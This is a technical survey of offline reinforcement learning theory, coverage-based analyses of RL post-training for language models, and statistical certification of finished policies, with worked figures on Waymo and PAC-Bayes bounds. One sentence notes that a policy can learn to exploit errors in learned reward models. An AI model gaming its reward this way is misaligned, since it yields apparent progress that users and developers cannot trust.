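- **First step:** the agent chooses between actions u and v. One has a slightly higher chance of a reward of 1 (½ + Δ instead of ½) and leads to a random state in group B. The other leads to a random state in group A. The learner knows neither which action is which nor which states belong to which group.
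- **Second step:** there is only one action, with no reward. It leads from any state in group A to final state A, and from any state in group B to final state B.
- **Third step:** action z earns 0 in final state A and 1 in final state B. One of the other two actions, x or y, costs 2 in both states, and the remaining one earns 1 in A and 0 in B.

The best policy takes the better first action and then z, for an expected return of 1.5 + Δ. The data come from a behaviour policy that chooses u and v equally often and always ends with z, so the concentrability coefficient of the best policy is 2.

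Four candidate functions are enough, one for each combination of which first action is better and which last action is bad. With optimal play, both final states are worth 1, so every candidate gives every middle state a value of 1. The class is therefore Bellman complete, but it contains no information about which middle states belong to which group.

The dataset never includes x or y, so the safe final choice is z. But z earns 1 only if the first action led to group B, and guessing the first action at random loses about half a point on average. The learner could identify the better first action from its rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. It could instead find a middle state that appears in both a first-step record and a second-step record. The dataset stores these transitions separately, so finding such a match takes about √S samples. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, either method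 takes about a million samples, even though there are only four candidate functions.

Recording whole episodes would solve this small example, because each episode would show which final state followed which first action. Liu, Snyder and Wei give a longer version in which whole episodes are not enough either. The required number of episodes is then limited by the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², apart from factors that depend on accuracy and are polynomial in H.

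The example does not contradict the guarantee for pessimism, because the class lacks the Q-functions of policies that end with z. Those functions give middle states in group A a value of 0 and those in group B a value of 1. A class that allowed for every possible grouping would be so large that the logarithm of its size would be proportional to S.

The following table, based mainly on a summary by Liu, Snyder and Wei, shows which combinations of assumptions allow efficient learning.

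| The class contains | The data cover | Further assumption | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true model | An optimal policy | None | Yes |
| Q* | The results of every action in every state | None | Yes |
| Every policy's Q-function | All policies | None | No |
| Q* | All policies | Bellman completeness | Yes |
| Every policy's Q-function | An optimal policy | Bellman completeness | Yes |
| Q* | An optimal policy | Bellman completeness | No |
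| Q* | An optimal policy | Bellman completeness and linear functions | Yes |
| Q* | An optimal policy | Bellman completeness and a large action gap | Yes |

With an action gap, small errors in estimating Q* cannot change which action looks best. In the example, the smallest gap is Δ, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ². For continuous actions, a condition on how quickly the value falls as the action moves away from the best one can replace the gap.

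Regularisation also works. It adds a penalty to the objective for departing from a reference policy, so a small error in the estimated values changes the policy only slightly. Liu, Snyder and Wei use this to prove the first sample bound for CQL with general function approximation, though the bound still assumes Bellman completeness.

### Errors that grow with every update

Experiments can help show how much these assumptions matter for real networks. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this on six standard control tasks in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021). For each task, they trained an agent with DQN, or a similar algorithm for continuous actions, and used its final policy as the target policy. They took features from the last hidden layer of the agent's value network, which should be able to represent the target policy's values well.

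The researchers then collected a million samples with the target policy and added data from other policies. They estimated the target policy's value with linear versions of fitted Q-iteration and least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD). LSTD solves directly for the function that repeated Bellman updates would converge to. The next table gives LSTD's root-mean-square error over 100 states. The true values averaged 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

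| Data | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| Plus 0.5 million random samples | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| Plus 1 million random samples | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| Plus 2 million random samples | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The extra data raised the error from 4% to 20% of the true value on Walker2d, and from 0.7% to 5% on Hopper. Fitted Q-iteration also generally got worse as the researchers added random data, and in some runs its error grew exponentially with the number of updates.

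Wang and colleagues also tested whether fitted Q-iteration was accurate enough to distinguish the target policy from four progressively weaker ones. Each dataset combined a million samples from the target policy with a million from one of the others. Each cell below gives the error in the target policy's estimated value, followed by the true difference between the two policies' values.

| Task | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
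|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | >1,000 / 26 | >1,000 / 35 | >1,000 / 146 | >1,000 / 146 |
| CartPole | 6.6 / 4.2 | >1,000 / 7.0 | 9.2 / 8.1 | 15.1 / 12.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 36 / 118 | 36 / 166 | 37 / 346 | 86 / 483 |
| Hopper | 36 / −4.8 | 36 / −4.4 | 165 / 6.0 | >1,000 / 17 |
| MountainCar | 1.5 / 0.7 | 2.2 / 1.5 | 2.4 / 2.6 | >1,000 / 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 121 / 5.3 | >1,000 / 34 | 43 / 35 | >1,000 / 108 |

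The error was larger than the difference in 19 of the 24 comparisons. (In two of the Hopper comparisons, the supposedly weaker policy was better.) The test is somewhat harsh, because errors in individual states can partly cancel when averaged. That could change the result in the close cases, but probably not in those with errors above 1,000.

These failures probably occurred because the features were not Bellman complete. Without that property, each update can magnify the previous error, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example. Poor coverage does not explain the failures, because at least a third of every dataset came from the target policy, so the concentrability coefficient was at most about 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling would have worked well on such favourable data.

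Wang and colleagues prove that fitted Q-iteration can work without completeness if the data closely resemble what the target policy would produce. In every direction of feature space, the average squared feature one step later must be less than 1/γ² times its average in the data. With γ = 0.99, the later average can exceed the average in the data by only about 2%.

### Evidence on newer methods

The 2021 experiments used linear functions of frozen features and only evaluated fixed policies. They did not show how a network would perform if it learned its features from the offline data. They also did not test CQL or other methods that keep a changing policy close to the data.

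Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation setting that gave the smallest true error, which made their experiments easier than real offline learning, where an engineer has only a dataset and cannot make that choice. Jiang and Xie point out that the double-sampling problem makes it difficult to choose between even two Q-functions when one of them is exactly right. One method, BVFT, groups state-action pairs that have nearly the same value as each other under both functions, then treats each group as one entry in a table. Rounding values to 1% of their range gives at most about 10,000 groups, whatever the number of states. However, the data must also cover the states the policy would visit in the simplified environment that the groups define, which is hard to check.

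Researchers have recently tried to rely less on completeness. With linear features, on-policy data are enough to prevent divergence. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) proposes weighting the data to avoid the completeness assumption. Such weights depend on how often the target policy visits each state, which is unknown.

Other recent methods still face poor coverage and accumulating errors. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) evaluates policies that choose among longer routines. Its error bounds contain a concentrability coefficient and grow with the effective horizon. According to *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), errors in learned value functions still compound through bootstrapping, especially under distribution shift.

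The same paper analyses policies formed by multiplying a pretrained policy's action probabilities by exp(βQ) and rescaling them to sum to 1. If the estimated Q-values are wrong by up to ε, an action's probability can be wrong by a factor of up to exp(2βε). With β = 10, this factor is about 7 when ε = 0.1 and about 400 when ε = 0.3. A smaller β lowers the factor, but it also limits how much the policy can improve when the estimates are accurate.

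## Reinforcement learning that starts from a language model

Uniformly random exploration is impractical for text, so training starts from a pretrained language model, called the base model, which writes fluent text and sometimes answers correctly. Some recent theoretical results therefore give bounds that depend on how often the base model succeeds instead of on the number of possible texts.

### One response as one action

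Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that if a checker scores only the finished text, token-by-token generation reduces to a contextual bandit, which has one decision per episode. The prompt is the context and the whole response is the action.

This removes several classical difficulties. The transitions are known, each new prompt is a reset, and errors cannot build up through Bellman updates, because there are no later steps to bootstrap from. These advantages disappear when the agent talks to a person or uses a tool.

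The guarantees still depend on other premises. Each possible response is a separate action, so the algorithm needs some way to find good responses. The policy class must contain a near-optimal policy, the prompts must come from one fixed distribution, and the reward must measure what the user wants.

### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the quality of a starting policy π by its response coverage:

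$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right].$$

Here Y*ₓ is the set of optimal responses to prompt x, which are the correct ones if the checker is pass-or-fail. The fraction is the expected number of attempts the model needs to write an optimal response, so lower values are better. Unlike the concentrability coefficient of a single text, it counts all correct responses together. If a model answers correctly 10% of the time, its coverage is 10 whether its correct answers are spread over a trillion wordings or all worded the same way.

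Coverage directly limits the failure rate of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. If each response is optimal with probability p, all N attempts miss with probability

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN} \le \frac{1}{pN}.$$

Averaging over prompts gives a failure rate of at most C/N.

Suppose the base model succeeds 50% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest. Its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51, so with 1,000 attempts the failure rate is at most 5.1%. The actual rate is about 0.002%. The bound is loose here because it must also hold for less favourable mixtures with the same coverage. If the model succeeded every time on 95% of prompts and 0.1% of the time on the other 5%, the failure rate would be 1.8%.

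A few prompts with very low success rates can also dominate the average. If the success rate is one in a billion on one prompt in a thousand, C exceeds a million, even though failing on all such prompts would reduce the reward by only 0.1%.

### How pretraining can produce coverage

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, which is a different goal from sometimes solving a problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect the two with the coverage profile:

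$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)} \ge N\right].$$

Cov at N is the share of responses drawn from the data distribution π_D that the trained model π̂ makes at least N times less likely than π_D does. A small value is provably necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to match the data distribution with about N attempts. The data must also contain good answers. If 10% of responses in the data are correct and Cov at N/10 is ε, best-of-N fails about 10ε of the time.

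Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, gives a much weaker guarantee. It implies that Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e), where KL is the divergence between the data distribution and the model over a whole response. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, so N would have to be about 7×10⁴³ to bring this bound down to 10%.

Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the data, and a training set of 500 examples contains none, which happens about 61% of the time. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives that answer probability zero, so the divergence is infinite, but the model still covers the other 99.9% of the data. Chen and colleagues' main theorem generalises this to models that maximise the likelihood of their training data. Its bound on the coverage profile has no spurious dependence on response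 length and improves as N grows.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the data distribution and that training finds the best fit. For linear models trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the coverage bound gets worse with length, though normalising the gradients fixes this. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to length while coverage did not. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while the divergence improved, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best starting point for further training.

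### Rewards are cheap to query, responses are hard to find

Poor coverage affects an algorithm's computing time differently from the number of rewards it needs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately. Their policies multiply the base model's probabilities by the exponential of a linear function of d known features. If the reward is also linear in those features, an existing algorithm can learn it from only about d²/ε² rewards for well-chosen responses, however bad the base model is.

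Finding those responses is the hard part, since the only way to search an exponentially large set is to sample from a model. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must be at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where R_max is the largest reward, and π*_β is the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the base model. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from every policy in the class.

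SpannerSampling uses samples from the base model to narrow the search to a manageable set of responses. The number of rewards it needs is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε, and its running time is polynomial in those quantities and the coverage ratio. Algorithms that only modify the training objective and explore with policies from the class cannot achieve both bounds.

A small coverage ratio can also mean that the target policy is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal regularised policy can make a response at most e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely than it was under the starting model. A correct answer with a starting probability of one in a billion therefore stays below one in 45,000, so an algorithm can meet the guarantee and still almost never solve that problem.

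### Prompts the base model cannot solve

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) drop the penalty and study what is needed to make correct answers nearly certain. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, made up of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. They also assume that some fixed linear function of known features scores each correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ.

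A version of policy gradient reaches a success rate of 1−ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries on prompts where the base model's chance of a correct response is at least α. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, that is 11,000 queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the base model is no better than random guessing, 1/α is kᴺ, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the number of tokens in the response. For a vocabulary of 32 and a response of 128 tokens, kᴺ is about 5×10¹⁹².

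The value of α can differ between prompts. To bring the overall error rate below ε, training has to succeed on all but a share ε of prompts, so the amount of training needed depends on the ε-quantile of the base model's success rate. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. They also show that pretraining good enough to remove it would make reinforcement learning nearly redundant. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining method can leave a share ε of prompts at the level of random guessing. With somewhat more, pretraining alone achieves an error of about ε.

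With process rewards, which score the response after each token, the number of queries no longer grows exponentially, because the agent can find each correct token in about k tries before moving on to the next. The bound falls to about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² queries, and Nk is only 4,096 in the example. But this requires a perfect judge of partial answers, and real problems usually have many correct solutions.

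In a synthetic test with the same length and vocabulary, 4 of 32 groups of prompts started with a success rate below 10⁻¹². Their success rate stayed at zero throughout 4,000 updates with outcome rewards, but rose with process rewards. The researchers also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Neither model solved any of the hardest problems in 64 attempts per problem. This doesn't prove that success is impossible, because a model with a 1% success rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

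### Losing coverage while reward rises

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing. Good initial coverage helps only if training preserves it. Huang and colleagues show that REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO, can destroy it. Their example has one prompt, and the policy has a separate score for each response, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Each update changes a response's score in proportion to

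$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\pi)\big),$$

where J is the current expected reward. For a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the first update is as follows:

| Response | Reward | Initial probability | Change in score ÷ learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 16.7% | +0.085 |
| Second-best | 0.97 | 33.3% | +0.160 |
| Each of 100 others | 0 | 0.5% | −0.002 |

The second-best response gains score almost twice as fast as the best one, because each response's update is proportional to its probability. Expected reward rises as both replace the bad responses, but the second-best response's lead over the best also grows. When the bad responses are nearly gone, the best may have become so rare that its score hardly changes. The analysis uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause this.

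Under the theorem, coverage can grow from 6 to the order of exp(1/(4√ε)), and bringing the shortfall to ε or less and keeping it there takes at least a comparable number of steps. At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, 0.2, the explicit bound is about 57 billion steps for ε = 0.0001 but only one step, and so vacuous, for ε = 0.01. The lost reward is small, because the second-best response is worse by just 3ε. Huang and colleagues illustrate a case with a larger loss, in which the rewards are 1 and 0.8 and REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99.

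A fixed KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty's weight must be at most about 0.02 to keep the final shortfall within 0.01. If the best response has become a million times rarer, the penalty's pull grows only with the logarithm of that factor, or about 14. The update multiplies this pull by the response's tiny probability, so the change is only about 5×10⁻⁸ times the learning rate.

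The example does not carry over directly to pass-or-fail rewards. With these rewards, the expected reward on a single prompt is the probability of a correct response, so coverage cannot get worse as the reward rises. But training on several prompts can raise the average reward while worsening coverage, because the policy uses the same weights for all of them. If success rises from 50% to 90% on one prompt and falls from 1% to 0.01% on another, the average reward rises from 25.5% to 45%, while coverage worsens from 51 to about 5,000.

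Training on a single prompt with answers graded pass or fail can still fail if the steps are too large. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) analyse REINFORCE and a simplified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO in which several answers to the same prompt are compared. They prove that small enough steps in the right direction raise the log-odds of success. In one of their examples, steps that are too large reduce the success rate to zero even though every update points in the right direction. The safe step size shrinks as responses get longer, which may explain why dividing updates by response length stabilises training.

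### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the base model. Their scheme, approximate policy mirror descent, repeats two steps:

1. It makes the current policy the new reference.
2. It trains the policy to maximise expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from that reference.

The exact solution of the second step multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Each round therefore raises the best response's probability relative to every other response's, however rare the best response is. With η = 1 in the example above, the ratio of its probability to the second-best response's grows by 3% per round, from 1:2 to almost 900:1 after 249 rounds. A strong penalty keeps each round easy, and the resets prevent the penalty from limiting the total improvement.

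If each round is accurate enough, the final shortfall after T rounds is at most

$$J^* - J(\pi_T) \le \frac{\log(2C_{\text{base}})}{\eta T}.$$

For a coverage of 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, this requires 249 rounds. A coverage of a million would require only about six times as many. In the 249-round case, the theorem also guarantees that, on at least 80% of prompts, the policy at every round is at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response.

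The accuracy requirement is severe. In the same example, the result of each round must be within a KL divergence of about 6×10⁻⁹ of the exact solution. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent can achieve this for softmax-linear policies, in which a response's score is a linear function of d fixed features, if the reward is linear in the same features. Their version of PPO without clipping then needs about

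$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}\,B^3\,d}{\varepsilon^3}$$

sampled responses, where B bounds the size of the features and reward weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 6 million responses for C = 6, B = 1, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, and 6 billion for ε = 0.01. This is a global guarantee, unlike the TRPO bound, which only limits how much one update can harm the policy.

A second version adds clipping, and its sample bound covers more general policies, provided the policy class contains every round's exact solution and the optimiser comes close enough to it. Clipping limits how much very large probability ratios can distort the estimates, but the KL penalty still keeps the policy near its reference. Whether clipping alone preserves coverage is an open question. The paper also proves guarantees for squared-error methods, including a close variant of the one used to train Moonshot's Kimi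 K2.

Several practical systems, including DeepSeek-R1, already reset the reference policy. But common training recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch, far too few to solve each round accurately, and some successful recipes omit the KL penalty. In Huang and colleagues' illustration with rewards of 1 and 0.8, the policy reached a reward of 0.99 after 520 steps when the reference was reset every 10 steps, and after 2,911 steps when it was reset every 100. Frequent resets may therefore work well even when the theorem's accuracy condition fails.

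### Training with and without initial coverage

Clay and colleagues tested the importance of coverage by changing it. They started with either the ordinary model or one they had first trained to produce a particular film quotation more often, then rewarded the model for producing that quotation. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward.

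| Model | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: after | Primed: before | Primed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

A third set of models, trained to avoid the quotation, stayed at zero. The largest model failed while a smaller one that started at 3.52% succeeded, which suggests that coverage mattered more than size. A denser reward, based on how closely the output resembled the quotation, raised the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%.

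The researchers repeated the test on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ordinary model improved from 3.9% to only 10.2%, while the primed model improved from 26.6% to 85.9%. A process reward that gave credit for five intermediate results raised the ordinary model to 92.2%. The suppressed model learned some of the steps but still never reached the right answer.

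These results support the theory's broad prediction, but initial coverage does not explain all of them. A start of 3.5% was enough for the quotation, but a start of 3.9% was not enough for the AIME problem. The process reward was also unusually informative, because the researchers designed it around the known solution to that one problem.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models score higher at small k but base models catch up at large k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.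 In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model solved all 29 school mathematics problems that training appeared to have fixed when it was given up to 64 attempts at each.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated why reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the text but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With the substituted tokens, the base model solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so higher accuracy did not require the loss of variety. But making the base model's likely responses even more likely,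 without using the trained model, did not consistently improve accuracy on these problems.

Evidence for new abilities comes mainly from agents that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. Training history may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mostly improved pass@1. The paper suggests this is because fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

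Part of this dispute is about how rarely a base model must solve a problem before solving it after training counts as a new ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 23% chance of solving it within 256. Training that raises the success rate to one in ten makes success within 256 attempts almost certain. This would count as a new ability under pass@256, but as amplification of an existing one under the coverage theory. KARL's comparison at sixteen attempts is even less useful for distinguishing new abilities from amplified ones.

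The lower bounds apply to problems that the base model almost never solves, in settings where only the final answer earns a reward. Neither side's evidence contradicts them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems give no learning signal without some external structure. Process rewards are one way to provide it.

### Frozen features, exact rewards and one prompt distribution

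The guarantees for PPO variants assume frozen features, but the features change when all of a language model's weights are trained. The theory also treats a response as a single unit. When η is set as the theorem requires, the exact solution of each round changes a response's probability by at most a factor of about 7.4. But raising the probability of each token in a 1,000-token response by a factor of 1.01 multiplies the response's probability by about 21,000.

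The rewards must also be exact, and a rising test score does not show that they are. Clay and colleagues trained models on random rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved at mathematics when the set of prompts was narrow, probably because training reinforced the correct answers it already tended to give. OLMo 3 got worse. With 100 mathematics prompts, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 65% to 62%. With 10,000 varied prompts, its scores collapsed on every benchmark they tracked. Learned reward models add errors of their own, which a policy can learn to exploit.

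Finally, both coverage and the final shortfall are averages over one distribution of prompts. A base model could have a coverage of 10 on school mathematics and a billion on research problems. Training on school mathematics would satisfy the theorem without guaranteeing any improvement on research problems.

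## Statistical bounds on a finished policy

Most premises about coverage, features and step sizes stop mattering once training is over and an engineer can freeze the policy and test it. Suppose each test episode gives a score between 0 and 1, and the engineer draws n test tasks independently from the distribution the policy will face. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\big|\text{average test score} - \text{expected score}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

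Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) give a bound for a fixed policy in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*. With 1,000 test episodes, the policy's expected score is within 4.3 percentage points of its average over those episodes, at 95% confidence. The policy and its environment together turn each random task into a score, and the proof assumes only that these scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The bound therefore does not depend on the number of weights, states or steps, so a network with a trillion weights needs no more test episodes than a lookup table for the same guarantee.

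The engineer has to run the policy. If that is too dangerous, they can use off-policy evaluation from logged data instead, which can need far more episodes.

### Three divided by n

A sharper bound is available when the policy never fails in the test. If it fails with probability p per episode, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. After n flawless episodes, one can reject at 95% confidence every p for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves

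$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln 20}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes n independent test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 episodes and 0.3% for 1,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one episode fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, to about 6.3/n.

This is still slow for rare harms. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that driverless cars have a rate no higher than that takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for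 the same fleet. Injuries are more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take only about 4 million injury-free miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo accumulated most of those miles by deploying the cars, so they could not have served as a test before release. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

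Over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while its benchmark for human drivers predicts about 50. Three events give an upper bound on the rate of 0.035 per million miles, far below the benchmark of 0.23. The bounds for single cities are weaker. The table applies the 3/n rule to the three cities with no such crashes.

| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
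|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Waymo lists all three as 100% reductions, but in Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of a clean record over that distance.

### How a test-set bound fails

The bound assumes that the policy does not change during the test. Waymo's figures combine data from every software version it has run without a driver, so they are mileage-weighted averages of past versions. Waymo approves each new release through a separate process.

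Choosing the policy by its test results also invalidates the bound. Suppose an engineer tests 50 checkpoints, each of which fails 5% of the time, on 100 fresh episodes each. There is about a 26% chance that at least one has no failures, and the 3/n rule would then wrongly put its failure rate at no more than 3%. Dividing δ by the number of checkpoints corrects for the selection but raises the bound to about 7%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes is usually better.

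Training makes the same kind of choice from a far larger set of policies. Wang and colleagues point out that the bound for a fixed policy no longer holds when it is computed from the episodes used to train that policy. They give a version that covers every policy in a finite class at once by replacing log(2/δ) with log(2|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the size of the class. For networks with a million 16-bit weights, bounding the error at 10 percentage points would require about 550 million episodes, compared with fewer than 200 for a fixed policy.

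Stopping the test at a convenient moment has a similar effect. An engineer who restarts the count after every failure will eventually see 100 successes in a row from any policy that sometimes succeeds. With a 5% failure rate, this takes about 3,400 episodes on average. Tests designed for continuous monitoring allow an engineer to stop at any time, but they give somewhat wider bounds.

Test samples can be dependent even when the test is conducted honestly. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot's data are heavily correlated because each movement limits what the robot can see and do next. Treating each episode as one sample removes the correlation within episodes but not between them. If a robot completes 1,000 flawless episodes, 100 in each of ten rooms, and success depends only on the room, the test contains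 ten independent samples. The bound on the failure rate in a new room is then 26%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent samples would give.

Finally, the tasks may change. Wang and colleagues distinguish the error due to a limited number of episodes, which shrinks as n grows, from the error due to a different environment, which does not. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its listed cities have no significant snowfall. Driving more miles on the same streets would not extend the bound to driving in a blizzard.

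### Certifying from the training environments

Environments held out for a test set can't be used to train the policy. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by certifying a policy on the same environments it was trained on, with a penalty for how much it learned from them. They apply to a randomised policy, which draws its weights from a distribution P before it acts. The engineer must choose a starting distribution P₀, called the prior, before seeing the environments.

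Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, carried this method over from supervised learning by treating a whole environment, such as a room full of obstacles, as one data point. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ over the N training environments,

$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

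The left side is the expected cost in a new environment, and the first term on the right is the average cost in the training environments. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75. A KL divergence of 10 gives a penalty of √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.10. A KL divergence of a million gives a penalty of about 22, which makes the bound vacuous because no cost exceeds 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.10 would then take 50 million training environments.

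The KL divergence can easily reach a million for a large network. If P and P₀ are normal distributions with the same spread, moving one weight by one standard deviation adds ½ to the divergence, so moving two million weights this far adds a million. Choosing one policy from a list of 50, by contrast, gives a divergence of at most log 50, or about 3.9.

Majumdar and colleagues trained their policies by minimising this bound. The next table sets the guaranteed failure rates, all at 99% confidence, beside the rates they measured afterwards. (They computed the guarantees with a slightly tighter form of the inequality.)

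| Task | What training adjusts | Training environments | Guaranteed failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles | Choice among 50 controllers | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Same | Same | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Same | Same | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Same | 10 continuous parameters | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| Robot arm grasping objects | Last three layers of a network | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
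| Drone avoiding obstacles | Choice among 100 controllers | 1,000 | 11.4% | 10% (2 of 20 flights) |

All the bounds are informative, and those for short lists of controllers are fairly tight. The grasping policy is the only neural network, and most of it was an image model kept frozen during training. Regularisation also seems to have helped it, since an otherwise identical network trained without the penalty succeeded on about 78% of new objects instead of 82%.

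A held-out test set would often have given a stronger guarantee than PAC-Bayes. Majumdar and colleagues tested the grasping policy on 1,000 new objects. Those results alone guarantee a success rate of about 79% at 99% confidence by the standard binomial calculation, compared with 70.6% from PAC-Bayes. Each simulated obstacle course took about a hundredth of a second to run, so testing on new ones would have taken little time. PAC-Bayes is more useful where environments are scarce, as with real homes or patients.

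The same comparison applies to Zhu and colleagues' certificates for Qwen3.5-4B, which use description length in place of the KL divergence. With about 400 fresh questions, each answered once, a test-set bound would be within roughly 6 percentage points of the measured accuracy, as close as the tightest of their bounds, and with 1,000 it would be within 4.

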